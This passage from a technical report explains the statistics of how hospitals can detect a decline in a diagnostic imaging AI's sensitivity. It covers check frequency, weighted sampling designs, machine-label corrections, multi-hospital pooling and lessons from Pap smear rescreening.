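Medical laboratories have the same problem with the machines that analyse blood. Staff regularly test a control specimen, whose correct value they know, to see whether the machine still measures properly. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2025), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, a reprint of an article from 2008, calculate the expected number of unacceptable results as

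E(Nu) = ΔPE × ANP,

where ΔPE is the added probability that a result is unacceptably wrong and ANP is the average number of results the laboratory reports while the fault lasts. Small faults spoil few results, and staff find large ones quickly, so the product peaks in between. In their example, where an error of up to 10% is tolerable, the worst fault is one that shifts every result by 4.7%.

Their curve drops to zero for very large faults because the laboratory holds back each batch of results until the next control specimen passes. A hospital can't usually hold back scan results for weeks, so even if its next check is certain to reveal a complete breakdown, patients will have been at risk for, on average, half the time between checks.

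The size of the failure also affects how a hospital should divide its checks. Suppose staff can label 7,800 scans a quarter. They can make one quarterly check and investigate if it finds 13 or more missed cases, or make three monthly checks of 2,600 scans and investigate if any of them finds seven or more. Either way, an unchanged AI causes a false alarm about once every five years. By the simple formula, a fall to 80% leads to about 24 extra missed cases with the quarterly check and 32 with the monthly ones, because each smaller sample is much less likely to reveal the fall. But if the AI stops flagging anybody, the monthly checks lead to about 45 extra missed cases, compared with 135 for the quarterly check. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin likewise advise laboratories worried about large errors to spread their control specimens among the patients' specimens rather than test them in groups. A hospital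 can get both advantages by examining each month's results separately for signs of a breakdown and combining them across months, for example in a CUSUM chart, to find smaller falls.

### The square-root rule

More frequent checks reduce harm but take more expert time. To compare the two, a hospital has to put them in the same units, for instance by deciding how many scans it would be willing to review to prevent one missed case. Let c be the work of one check, f the number of failures per month, and H the harm that a failing AI does each month. If failures are rare and staff repair each one as soon as they detect it, the total cost per month is approximately

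c/T + f × H × T(1/P − 1/2).

The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of undetected failures. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

T = √[c / (f × H × (1/P − 1/2))].

At this interval the two terms are equal. Suppose the invented hospital expects one failure a year, always a fall to 80%, and would review 500 scans to prevent one missed case. Then f is 1/12 and H is 10 × 500 = 5,000. With checks of 7,800 scans and 80% power,

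T = √[7,800 / (5,000 × 0.75 / 12)] = 5.0 months.

The hospital would review 1,560 scans a month on average, and a failure would cost 37.5 extra missed cases.

Because of the square root, four times the harm halves the best interval between checks. A hospital that reads 40,000 scans a month with the same AI would miss 40 extra cases a month during a failure instead of ten. Each check would need no more scans than before, so the hospital should run one every two and a half months. Its review work would double, and so would the extra missed cases per failure.

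If nobody else reads the scans the invented AI leaves unflagged, a hospital should value a missed case at no more than about 940 scan reviews in this calculation. Even when the AI works normally, about one in 940 unflagged scans is a missed case, so a hospital willing to review more than that to find one should have experts read all of them rather than a sample.

Acheson Duncan introduced this kind of calculation to factory inspection in 1956. He showed how to choose the sample size, sampling interval and alarm limits together to maximise a factory's average net income. His charts tracked measurements, such as the width of a part. In *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* (1975), Montgomery, Heikes and Mance extended the approach to processes that can fail in several ways and to charts that count defective items, which are closer to counts of an AI's errors.

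Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, applied a more general version in two Indian foundries. They compared the cheapest plan with a conventional one that tested 30 castings every hour. In the first foundry, the cheapest plan tested 28 castings every 80 minutes with a more sensitive alarm, and reduced the expected cost by 14%. In the second, it tested 32 castings every 23 minutes and reduced the cost by a third. When they varied the assumptions for the first foundry, more frequent failures shortened the best interval and costlier false alarms lengthened it. The formula above can also allow for false alarms by including their cost in c. If 5% of checks lead to a needless investigation, c increases by 5% of the cost of an investigation.

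### Why prevalence counts twice

A rarer disease requires larger checks, but it also means that a failing AI misses fewer patients each month. Both effects lengthen the best interval. If prevalence falls by a factor of ten, c becomes ten times as large and H a tenth as large, so T becomes ten times as long:

| Prevalence | Scans per check | Extra missed cases a month | Best interval | Scans reviewed per month | Extra missed cases per failure |
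|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,800 | 10 | 5 months | 1,560 | 37.5 |
| 0.5% | 15,600 | 5 | 10 months | 1,560 | 37.5 |
| 0.1% | 78,000 | 1 | 50 months | 1,560 | 37.5 |

The last two columns don't change when the disease is rarer. The hospital does the same amount of work each month and accepts the same number of extra missed cases per failure, but those cases build up over a longer time.

The same happens if the hospital labels a fixed 80 scans a month and investigates any missed case. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses about 63 extra cases before staff find one, whether prevalence is 1% or 0.1%. That takes about six months at 1% and more than five years at 0.1%. Staff label one scan in 125, so the AI misses about 125 patients before one of them appears in the sample. It would have missed about half of those at 90% sensitivity too.

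A 50-month interval has little practical use. The vendor will probably have updated the software several times by then, and the hospital may have replaced its scanners. For a disease this rare, purely random checks can't provide timely protection at a reasonable cost, so the hospital needs a cheaper way to find cases the AI misses. The calculation also gives every missed case the same weight, but some rare diseases are unusually dangerous. If missing a case did four times as much harm, the best interval at 0.1% prevalence would still be 25 months.

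### When nobody knows how often the AI fails

The failure rate, f, is the least certain number in the formula. A hospital that has used its AI for three years without finding a failure can conclude from the rule of three only that failures probably happen no more than about once a year. Even that is too confident if its checks could have missed a failure.

A moderate error in estimating the failure rate does limited damage. If the hospital misjudges the rate by a factor of four, it will choose an interval twice or half the best one, and the total cost will rise by 25%. Murthy and Rambabu also found that their best plan was not very sensitive to errors in the costs. But if the hospital misjudges the failure rate by a factor of 100, the total cost will be about five times as high as necessary.

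Operations researchers have proposed ways to schedule checks with less information. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a thesis based on Duncan's model, proposes changing the interval when the rate of disturbances changes. A hospital could likewise check a new AI often and lengthen the interval if several checks find nothing wrong. This is reasonable only if the checks have enough power to find a problem.

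Three other assumptions matter:

- Failures are as likely in one month as in another. Murthy and Rambabu defend this for random faults but note that some causes, such as tool wear, are predictable. For a diagnostic AI, a software update is a predictable risk.
- The fall is sudden. If sensitivity instead declines by one percentage point a month, the AI misses about 50 extra patients in the first ten months, compared with 100 after a sudden ten-point fall. By the end of that time, though, it is missing just as many each month.
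- Staff repair the AI, or stop using it, as soon as a check signals. If the vendor takes two months to correct the fault and the hospital keeps using the software, that adds 20 missed cases.

The first of these is a good reason to make an extra check after an update instead of waiting for the next scheduled one. The invented hospital would take just over three weeks to read 7,800 scans with the new version. If the update had lowered sensitivity to 80%, the AI would miss about eight extra patients in those weeks, and the check would have an 80% chance of revealing the problem. With only the scheduled checks every five months, the AI would miss an average of 37.5 extra patients before a check revealed it.

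### How medical laboratories set the frequency

Laboratories have made regular checks for much longer, but most still schedule them at fixed time intervals. Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams explain in *Frequency of QC Testing* that US regulations require laboratories to test control materials at least once on each day that they test patients' specimens. Westgard QC's *Chronic Questions on QC Frequency* points out that this minimum is the same for a laboratory that tests 20 specimens a day and one that tests 10,000.

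Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin illustrate the problem with scheduling checks by time alone by comparing two laboratories that both test controls every morning. One tests 100 patients a day and the other 200. If a serious fault develops at midday, the first laboratory produces 50 bad results before the next check and the second produces 100. They therefore suggest that a laboratory should decide how many unacceptable results it could tolerate from an undetected fault, for instance fewer than one on average, and use that limit to calculate how many patients it can test between checks. That number depends heavily on the machine's precision. In their example, reducing the random variation in measurements by about a sixth raises it from 57 to 394, because even a small fault is then easy to distinguish from chance.

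This advice has spread slowly. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality-control methods, the model that Parvin published in 2008 remained obscure and mostly impractical until other researchers began turning its equations into simple graphs in 2016. *Internal quality control* reports surveys of 700 to 900 laboratories worldwide. In 2017, 49% checked once a day, and only 14% said that they set the frequency according to the risk to patients. By 2021, 54% checked once a day. One laboratory specialist told the journalist Anne Paxton that staff tend to run controls when it is convenient, for example at shift changes or when there are fewer specimens to test.

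A hospital could easily fall into the same habit with its AI. But it can't adopt the laboratories' target of less than one bad result per fault. With 80% power, the hypothetical hospital would need a check every four days to keep the average below one extra missed case, but each check needs 7,800 scans and the hospital reads only about 1,300 in four days. A laboratory can check that often because two control specimens with known values are enough to reveal a serious fault, whereas 99 out of 100 random scans provide no information about sensitivity.

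### How much harm a missed case does

A missed case does not always harm the patient. According to *Don't rely solely on Sigma values to determine QC frequency*, the risk from a wrong laboratory result depends on the reliability of the test, how likely the error is to cause a wrong medical decision, and how severe the resulting harm would be. The same considerations apply to a missed finding on a scan.

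The severity of a failure depends on the disease and on whether earlier treatment would help. A missed bleed in the skull can kill a patient within hours. Missing a small lung nodule may do little harm if a later scan will probably show it, and if no treatment would change the outcome, the main harm may be to the patient's plans. Some errors delay a diagnosis rather than miss it. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hypothetical emergency department where an AI moved urgent head scans to the top of the reporting list. The software was not approved for children, so a child with a bleed stayed in the ordinary queue and the report came several hours late. A radiologist did find the bleed, and the delay might not have mattered for a less urgent condition.

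Checks can be less frequent if a clinician still reads every scan. Brady and colleagues note that almost all approved AI models assist radiologists rather than replace them, and that radiologists typically notice the software's errors before they finish the report. Suppose radiologists at the invented hospital find 80% of the diseased patients the AI misses. A ten-point fall in sensitivity would then leave two extra patients undiagnosed each month instead of ten. The best interval between checks would lengthen by a factor of √5, from five months to about 11.

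But hospitals should be cautious about relying on radiologists to find the patients the AI misses, because radiologists may miss the same patients or defer to the AI (automation bias). If they found only half of those patients, the best interval between checks would be about seven months. A hospital can estimate the true share they find only from cases in which it knows the AI was wrong, and it will have few of these.

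### When the AI reads alone

A failure does the most harm when no clinician looks at the scan. Nash and colleagues discuss this situation for chest X-rays, which make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an AI that reported normal X-rays by itself would save radiologists a great deal of time. UK law still requires a human to sign off each report, but a product from Oxipit is already certified in Europe to report chest X-rays with no abnormality.

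Hospitals normally find many reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare one reader's findings with another's. When an AI reports alone, there is no second reading to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists reread randomly chosen cases, which would then be one of the few ways to discover missed disease before patients became ill. Brady and colleagues similarly suggest periodically comparing an autonomous AI's findings with the truth in a set number of randomly chosen cases. They expect the right frequency to depend on the disease, its prevalence and the risk to the patient if the software fails.

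Developers can make autonomous software safer by setting it to flag anything doubtful. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which this gave sensitivities above 99% and specificities of 28% to 67%. The AI would report alone on only about a third to two-thirds of healthy patients and leave the rest to radiologists.

Such a high starting sensitivity makes a decline easier to detect. Suppose the invented hospital's AI has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, and reports alone on the roughly 4,950 scans a month that it considers normal. It misses one diseased patient a month. Radiologists reread 500 of these scans at random each month and investigate if they find two or more missed cases. An unchanged AI would cause a false alarm about once every 17 years. If sensitivity fell to 89%, each check would have about a 30% chance of detecting the drop, so the AI would miss about 28 extra patients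 before anyone noticed. In the earlier example, where staff also labelled 500 scans a month, the AI would miss 120 extra patients, but an attentive radiologist could have caught most of them, whereas all 28 patients here would receive a normal report.

### What guidance and regulations require

Professional bodies agree that riskier uses should be checked more often, but they leave most of the details to hospitals. The Royal College suggests regular review for acute findings such as a collapsed lung and lighter monitoring for less risky uses, so that the checks don't cancel out the time the AI saves.

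Brady and colleagues set a minimum frequency of once a year, but they are inconsistent about what should happen that often. One passage calls for re-evaluating the performance of every AI model in clinical use. Another asks only for re-evaluating the need to assess performance, which a committee could do without looking at any scans. They also acknowledge that periodic checks delay any response to a failure. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, are clearer in calling for a rigorous yearly assessment of high-risk tools, which they say include software used for triage or diagnosis. They suggest that other tests could be daily, monthly or twice a year.

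All three documents recommend extra checks after changes to the software, the scanners or the way the department works. The Royal College's breast-screening example shows why scheduled checks are not enough. After an upgrade to the mammography system, the AI flagged nearly 50% of the examinations until staff recalibrated its threshold. Clinicians would almost certainly notice so many flags, but a similar upgrade that made the AI flag too few patients would be much harder to notice without a check.

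Regulations for related activities set specific frequencies. Besides the daily controls in US laboratories, Mahmood and colleagues cite the US Mammography Quality Standards Act, which requires clinics to compare their mammography findings with biopsy results every year. They propose it as a model for AI. Rules for medical devices mostly apply to manufacturers. The Royal College explains that British regulations made in 2024 require manufacturers to monitor each device's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Article 86 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation required makers of higher-risk devices to update a safety report at least once a year. A manufacturer can write such a report without drawing a random sample at any particular hospital.

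None of the Royal College, Brady and colleagues, or Mahmood and colleagues says how many cases a check should include, and without that number a minimum frequency does little to ensure that a failure is noticed soon. If the invented hospital labelled 500 random scans once a year and investigated only when the AI had missed at least three cases in that sample, it would satisfy a yearly requirement but take 12 years on average to notice that sensitivity had fallen to 80%.

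## Can the same amount of expert review reveal more?

A simple random sample uses expert time badly when a disease is rare. In the invented hospital, 94% of randomly drawn scans are AI-negative, and only about one in 940 of those is a missed case. But staff usually know something about a scan before an expert opens it, such as the AI's score or what the radiologist wrote. They can learn more from each review by using this information to choose which scans experts see, as long as the analysis accounts for how they chose them.

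### Separate samples for flagged and unflagged scans

A hospital can sample AI-positive and AI-negative cases separately instead of leaving the mix to chance. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, work out the statistics for algorithms that search health records for a diagnosis, and the same method suits software that reads images. Experts review all the AI-positive cases and a random sample of the AI-negative ones. If they confirm disease in a of the flagged cases, and find c missed cases among m drawn from the N unflagged ones, then

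estimated missed cases: M = c × N / m

estimated sensitivity: S = a / (a + M).

The weight N/m is the number of unflagged cases that each reviewed unflagged case represents. Suppose experts at the invented hospital confirm disease in 90 of the 585 flagged scans and find one missed case among 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged scans. With the weight, M is 9.4 and S is 90.5%. Sensitivity would seem to be 90/91, or 99%, if the weight were left out.

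Only M is uncertain, because every flagged case has a label. If r = c/m, the variances are

Var(M) = N² × (1 − m/N) × r(1 − r) / (m − 1)

Var(S) = [a / (a + M)²]² × Var(M).

In the example, the standard deviation of S is about eight percentage points. Tang and colleagues calculate the confidence interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps it below 100%. Here the interval runs from 60% to 98%.

These formulas fail when the sample contains no missed cases, which would happen about a third of the time at this hospital. The estimate is then 100% with a variance of zero, so staff need the rule of three instead. The method also assumes that every expert label is right. Tang and colleagues applied it to an algorithm that looks for recurrences of breast cancer in the records of 3,336 patients. Experts read between 125 and 175 charts of unflagged patients. In their simulations, the method was much less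 biased than an unweighted analysis.

Reviewing every flagged scan gives the exact positive predictive value for the month, but it can be a poor way to measure sensitivity. If q is the positive predictive value, and experts review n₊ flagged and n₋ unflagged scans, then apart from the finite-population correction

Var(S) ≈ S²(1 − S)² × [(1 − q)/(n₊q) + (1 − r)/(n₋r)].

For the invented hospital, the expression in square brackets is 5.5/n₊ + 940/n₋, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged scans. This is how 1,000 reviews would perform, with the finite-population correction included:

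| Use of 1,000 reviews | AI-positive scans | AI-negative scans | Standard deviation of measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 59 | about 941 | 9.0 points |
| All AI-positive scans, then AI-negative ones | 585 | 415 | 13.2 points |
| Best split for sensitivity | 71 | 929 | 8.9 points |
| AI-positive scans already labelled | 0 | 1,000 | 8.3 points |

The best split of expert review between flagged and unflagged scans is hardly better than a simple random sample. Sampling the two groups separately helps more if the AI is poor. At a sensitivity of 50%, the best split would reduce the variance by about a quarter. Separate sampling also helps if doctors follow up every flagged scan anyway and their conclusions are reliable enough to serve as reference labels, because the experts can then spend all their time on unflagged scans.

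### Reviewing more scans near the threshold

Most diagnostic AI calculates a score for each scan and flags those above a threshold. A missed case may well score just below it, since the software often detects something but not enough to flag the scan. Suppose eight of the invented hospital's ten missed cases are among the 471 highest-scoring AI-negative scans, the top 5%. Eighty random reviews of those 471 scans would find 80 × 8/471 = 1.4 missed cases on average. Eighty random reviews across all the AI-negative scans would find 0.085, one-sixteenth as many.

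Reviewing only the high-scoring scans would leave out two of the ten cases the AI missed. This would raise the measured sensitivity only slightly, from 90% to 92% (90/98). A new kind of failure could cause a larger error. If a scanner upgrade made the AI miss ten more patients and give all of them very low scores, its true sensitivity would fall to 80%, but the measured sensitivity would be 91% (80/88), because the high-scoring group would still contain only eight missed cases.

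Staff therefore have to review some of the other 8,944 scans too, and give each case a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. If πᵢ is that probability for case i, the estimated number of missed cases is

M = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the missed cases that the experts find.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952. A missed case has probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and counts as 1/πᵢ cases if it does. On average it therefore contributes πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, whatever its score. This makes the estimate of M right on average, but only if every case has some chance of selection. Missed cases with no chance of selection contribute nothing, even if the hospital repeats the check for years.

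Researchers use similar weights to correct for verification bias. Arifin, Yusof and Nadaroglu (2025) compared several such corrections in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. In one of their datasets, on a test that shines light through the breast, only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. The lowest prevalence they simulated was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about how well the corrections work for a disease found in 1% of patients.

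A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman gives the best division of reviews between groups. Each group's share should be proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it, which for missed cases is √[r(1 − r)]. For 1,000 reviews of AI-negative scans, the rule assigns 313 to the high-scoring group and 687 to the rest. The table assumes that all the AI-positive scans already have labels.

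| High-scoring scans reviewed | Other AI-negative scans reviewed | Standard deviation if 8 of 10 missed cases score high | Standard deviation if scores are uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 8.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 80 | 920 | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 313 | 687 | 4.8 points | 9.6 points |
| 471 | 529 | 5.1 points | 11.1 points |

If the assumption about scores is right, the best plan is as precise as about 2,500 ordinary random reviews of AI-negative scans. If missed cases are no more common among high scores, the plan is slightly worse than a simple random sample. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where risk-guided sampling improved precision when missed cases were concentrated in some risk groups but offered little benefit when the scores were poor predictors.

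They suggest starting with a simple random sample and using its results to decide whether to favour the riskier groups. This is sensible for common conditions, but a pilot of 1,000 AI-negative scans at the invented hospital would find about one missed case, too few to show where the others are. The hospital should instead look at the scores of the cases the AI missed in its pre-deployment evaluation. Even then, it should sample more low-scoring scans than the best plan requires, because the pattern of scores may change when the AI fails.

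The plan also makes it easier to notice a fall in sensitivity. The 313 high-scoring scans would normally include about five missed cases a month, or about 11 if sensitivity fell to 80% and the scores kept the same pattern. If staff investigate whenever they find ten or more, each monthly check has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 61% chance of detecting the fall. If they instead check 1,000 randomly chosen AI-negative scans and investigate at four or more missed cases, the chance of a false alarm is 2% and the chance of detecting the fall is 17%. By the earlier delay formula, the AI would miss about 11 extra patients before a check revealed the fall under the plan, compared with 56 under random sampling.

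A single missed case can change the estimate considerably, though. Each missed case from the high-scoring group counts as 1.5 cases, while each one from the rest counts as 13. If experts find five in the high-scoring group and none in the rest, the estimated sensitivity is 92%. If they also find one in the rest, it drops to 81%. A single case like that is a reason to review more low-scoring scans before drawing a conclusion.

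Some hospitals will not have confidence scores. In its 2026 practice parameter, the American College of Radiology (ACR) encourages but does not require manufacturers to provide them where regulations allow. Without scores, a hospital can still sample more heavily from groups in which it expects errors, such as scans from a new machine, and weight the results in the same way.

### Cases where the AI and the report disagree

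The radiologist's report may be a better guide to missed cases than the AI's score. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, consider it unrealistic for experts to settle every case in routine monitoring. They suggest sampling disagreements, cases in which radiologists overruled the AI, and cases from safety reports and peer review. These are good places to look for errors, but safety reports, like other reports from users, can't provide an error rate.

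Reviewing every disagreement avoids that problem but, as described earlier, leaves out the errors that the AI and the report share. Diseased patients fall into four groups:

| | Report finds the disease | Report misses the disease |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | A | B |
| AI does not flag the case | C | X |

The true sensitivity is (A + B) / (A + B + C + X). If staff review the disagreements and the cases that both called positive, they don't know X, so they can calculate only an upper limit, (A + B) / (A + B + C).

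This can hide a real fall in sensitivity. Suppose the invented AI finds 90 patients a month and misses ten. Radiologists find eight of those ten, so the sensitivity estimated from the disagreements is 90/98, or 92%. The AI's true sensitivity then drops from 90% to 80%. Because the radiologists have come to rely on the AI, they find only ten of the 20 patients it now misses, and the measured sensitivity is 80/90, or 89%. It has fallen by only three points while the true sensitivity has fallen by ten, and the number of patients whom everybody missed has risen from two to ten.

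Expert review can reveal more if it includes a random sample of the cases that the AI and the reference label both called negative. In the earlier study of 4,946 emergency head scans, nobody reviewed 4,579 such cases. If experts had read a random sample of about 640 of them and found no bleeds, they could have ruled out 20 or more hidden bleeds with 95% confidence.

Suppose the invented hospital reviews all AI-negative scans whose report suggests disease, and draws the rest of its 1,000 reviews from the agreed negatives. If the reports suggest disease in nine of the ten missed cases and in 2% of healthy patients, the hospital reviews about 197 disagreements and has 803 reviews left for the 9,218 agreed negatives. The standard deviation of the measured sensitivity is then 2.9 points, compared with 8.3 if all 1,000 reviews are drawn at random from the AI-negative scans. If the reports suggest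 disease in only five of the missed cases, the standard deviation is 6.5 points.

Staff can't assume the smaller figure in advance. Even if the 803 agreed negatives contain no disease, all 9,218 could still include about 33 missed cases, and the AI's sensitivity could be as low as 68%. The benefit therefore depends on how often radiologists and the AI miss the same patients, which a small sample of agreed negatives can barely measure.

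### A few expert labels and many machine labels

Machine labels can also help after analysts draw the sample for expert review. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, analysts estimate a quantity using machine labels for every case, and use expert labels for a random sample to correct the estimate for the machine's errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method suits medical outcomes that need expert review, because software can produce predictions for a whole group of patients while experts label only a few.

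Suppose a hospital wants to know the share of AI-negative cases that are missed cases. Let Z be 1 if the expert finds disease and 0 if not, and let g be the machine's label in the same form. Experts label L random cases, and another U cases have only machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

estimated share = λ × (mean of g in the U cases) + mean of (Z − λg) in the L cases.

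The first term is the machine's answer, and the second corrects it. The number λ sets how much weight the machine's answer gets. At λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of the expert labels. For any λ chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the machine is biased, because the same bias appears in both terms and cancels. A good choice of λ makes the variance no larger than with expert labels alone.

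As an example, take an AI that looks for a common finding on chest X-rays. A program labels 2,000 AI-negative cases from their reports, and experts look at the images for 200 of them, chosen at random:

| | Expert finds it | Expert does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program labels it positive | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Program labels it negative | 2 | 176 | 178 |
| Total | 19 | 181 | 200 |

The program labels 180 of the other 1,800 cases positive, or 10%. With λ = 1, the estimated share of missed cases is 10% + (19 − 22)/200 = 8.5%. The best λ for these counts is about 0.69, and it gives

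0.69 × 10% + (19 − 0.69 × 22)/200 = 8.8%.

The experts' labels alone give an estimate of 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Adding the machine labels reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 points. Getting it that low with expert labels alone would take about 490 of them.

The program in this example finds 89% of the expert's positives, and 77% of its positive labels are right. *ModaLens* (2026) reports the same two figures for an automated labeller of chest X-ray reports, but measures them against labels from a radiologist who read only the reports, so they don't reflect mistakes in the reports themselves.

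When a disease is rare, machine labels may barely reduce the variance. Suppose the invented hospital's machine labels have 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and experts review 1,000 random AI-negative scans. About 198 of the 9,415 AI-negative scans have a positive machine label, but fewer than ten of those 198 patients have the disease. The best λ is 0.04, which reduces the variance by about 4%. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance many times larger than using no machine labels. If the specificity were 99.9%, the best λ would reduce the variance by about 43%.

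Even good labelling software may fall short of that. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o got 98.6% of labels right on reports of arm X-rays, but its 1.4% error rate is higher than the invented hospital's prevalence. The hospital would gain more by using such labels to choose which scans to review, as in the disagreement plan above, than by using them to adjust a simple random sample.

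*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lets planners estimate the gain beforehand. Its formulas use the machine's sensitivity and specificity to calculate how many expert labels a study needs, and they reduce to the ordinary formulas when the machine labels are uninformative. The paper also warns that treating predicted labels as real observations produces too many false positives in statistical tests.

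Medical tests of the method have so far included monitoring tasks quite different from reading scans. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies a version with several machine labellers to thyroid screening and to two kinds of AI-written hospital summaries. For one summary task, the researchers paired each summary with the real laboratory record and an altered copy, so errors were as common as correct answers. Results from such balanced data probably overstate the benefit for a hospital looking for a few missed cases among thousands of negatives.

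### Pooling results across hospitals

Large hospitals that use the same AI can pool their samples, as small clinics can. Suppose 20 hospitals like the invented one each label 500 random scans a month. Their combined 10,000 scans would normally include about ten missed cases. If they investigate whenever they find 16 or more missed cases, the chance of a false alarm is 5% a month, and the chance of detecting a fall to 80% at every hospital is 84%. One hospital working alone would take a year on average to notice the same fall. Pooling therefore works well for faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad software update.

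A pooled check is poorly suited to detecting a fault at one hospital. If sensitivity drops to 50% at one of the 20 hospitals and stays at 90% elsewhere, the pooled figure is still 88%. The expected number of missed cases in the combined sample rises only from ten to 12, and the check signals just 16% of the time, while the failing AI misses 40 extra patients a month. Assessing that hospital's 500 scans separately, and investigating if at least three cases were missed, would reveal the fall 46% of the time.

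The network should therefore analyse the hospitals separately as well as together. However, 20 separate checks would cause a false alarm somewhere in the network about every three or four months. A stricter limit at each hospital would reduce the false alarms but also make local failures harder to detect.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a registry that compares results across hospitals, in November 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join. The registry now covers 12 uses, including detecting bleeds in the skull, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs, according to the ACR. Fees start at $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations.

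Assess-AI uses a language model to label cases instead of having experts label a random sample. Hospitals send the registry the diagnostic AI's results, information about the scans and patients, and the text of the radiology reports with names removed. The language model decides whether each report describes the disease. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call this label "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it. The registry calculates concordance, the share of cases in which the diagnostic AI and the label agree, and hospitals can investigate disagreements in their own cases.

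Concordance, like overall accuracy, barely changes when the AI's sensitivity falls. With the machine labels described above, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would lower concordance at the invented hospital only from 93.1% to 92.9%. Chance alone moves the monthly figure by more than that. Hospitals would learn more from counting the cases in which the report is positive and the AI is negative, which would rise from about 198 to 226 a month.

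The dashboard shows each hospital's concordance beside the national rate and its 95% confidence interval, according to ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025). That interval shows how precise the national average is, not how much hospitals normally vary. If 50 hospitals each contributed 10,000 scans and the registry calculated the interval in the usual way, it would extend only 0.07 points either side of the average. A typical hospital would fall outside it in almost four months out of five, because its monthly figure varies by about half a point either way. Staff should therefore also consider the uncertainty in their own hospital's result before concluding that it differs from the rest.

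A hospital's overall results can look normal even when its AI performs poorly on one scanner or one group of patients. Awais and Rehman propose that each hospital keep a local performance profile for its AI, with results broken down by scanner, imaging protocol, patient group and care setting. They compare it to an antibiogram, the table hospitals use to record which antibiotics work against their local bacteria. But the more finely the results are divided, the fewer diseased patients each group contains. If the invented hospital labelled every scan for a month and the scans came equally from five scanners, each scanner would have about 20 diseased patients. That is enough to detect a fall to 70% about 80% of the time, but smaller falls would be missed more often. Pooling can help here too, if hospitals combine results from the same model of scanner instead of averaging over all their equipment.

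More data of this kind should become available. ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, announced in December 2026 that the FDA had hired it to build a public monitoring system for AI devices. ECRI plans to analyse 12 months of performance data from hospitals across the country and is recruiting participants until March 2027.

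## What have random rechecks found where they have been used?

Laboratories rechecked random samples of human readers' work long before hospitals had diagnostic AI. Those rechecks found missed disease, but they can overstate the first readers' accuracy because second readers miss some cases too. Results for AI are scarcer and harder to interpret.

### One negative smear in ten

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a cytotechnologist (a laboratory worker trained to read cells) searches a slide of cells from the cervix for early signs of cancer. Abnormal slides go to a senior colleague, but a slide the cytotechnologist considers negative might never get a second look. US regulations therefore require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of negative cases before reporting the results. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the rechecker must be a supervisor or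 an experienced cytotechnologist. Staff must select the cases at random from the whole caseload, but also include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

Because the sample is weighted towards risky cases, the error rate among the rechecked slides will overstate the rate among all negative slides unless the laboratory analyses the two groups separately. When a woman has cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the rule also requires the laboratory to recheck every negative smear of hers from the past five years that it still has.

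Random rechecks turn up few errors. In the study *Weekly rescreening of 10% of the total cervical Papanicolaou smears*, staff rechecked 3,097 of the 31,914 smears that a laboratory received over nine months. The two readings disagreed in 29 cases, and seven of these were errors in the first report. If the rechecked smears were a random sample, all the smears together contained about 72 such errors, though with only seven found, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 150.

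The CDC, the US public health agency, lists a study at a teaching hospital with a similar result. Reviewers there rechecked 3,962 smears, some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients, and found an error rate of 0.28%. They also rechecked 422 smears taken in the five years before a confirmed high-grade lesion or cancer, and found an error rate of about 25%. Many of these women probably already had lesions when the smears were taken, so there were many more abnormalities to miss. Reviewers who know that a woman later developed a lesion may also read her old slides more suspiciously. Looking back in this way finds individual mistakes efficiently, but it can't show how often the laboratory makes them.

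A random tenth of the slides will also contain only about a tenth of the missed lesions. In Brazil, Tavares, de Sousa and colleagues (2008) had cytologists look quickly at 6,135 smears before the routine screening, a method called rapid prescreening. They compared this with two other methods, apparently on the same smears. Rapid prescreening identified 132 additional abnormal smears, a review of smears chosen by clinical risk identified 32, and a 10% random review identified seven. A random tenth would have included about 13 of the 132, so most of the difference between rapid prescreening and random review comes from the number of slides that got a second look.

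### When the second reader misses the lesion too

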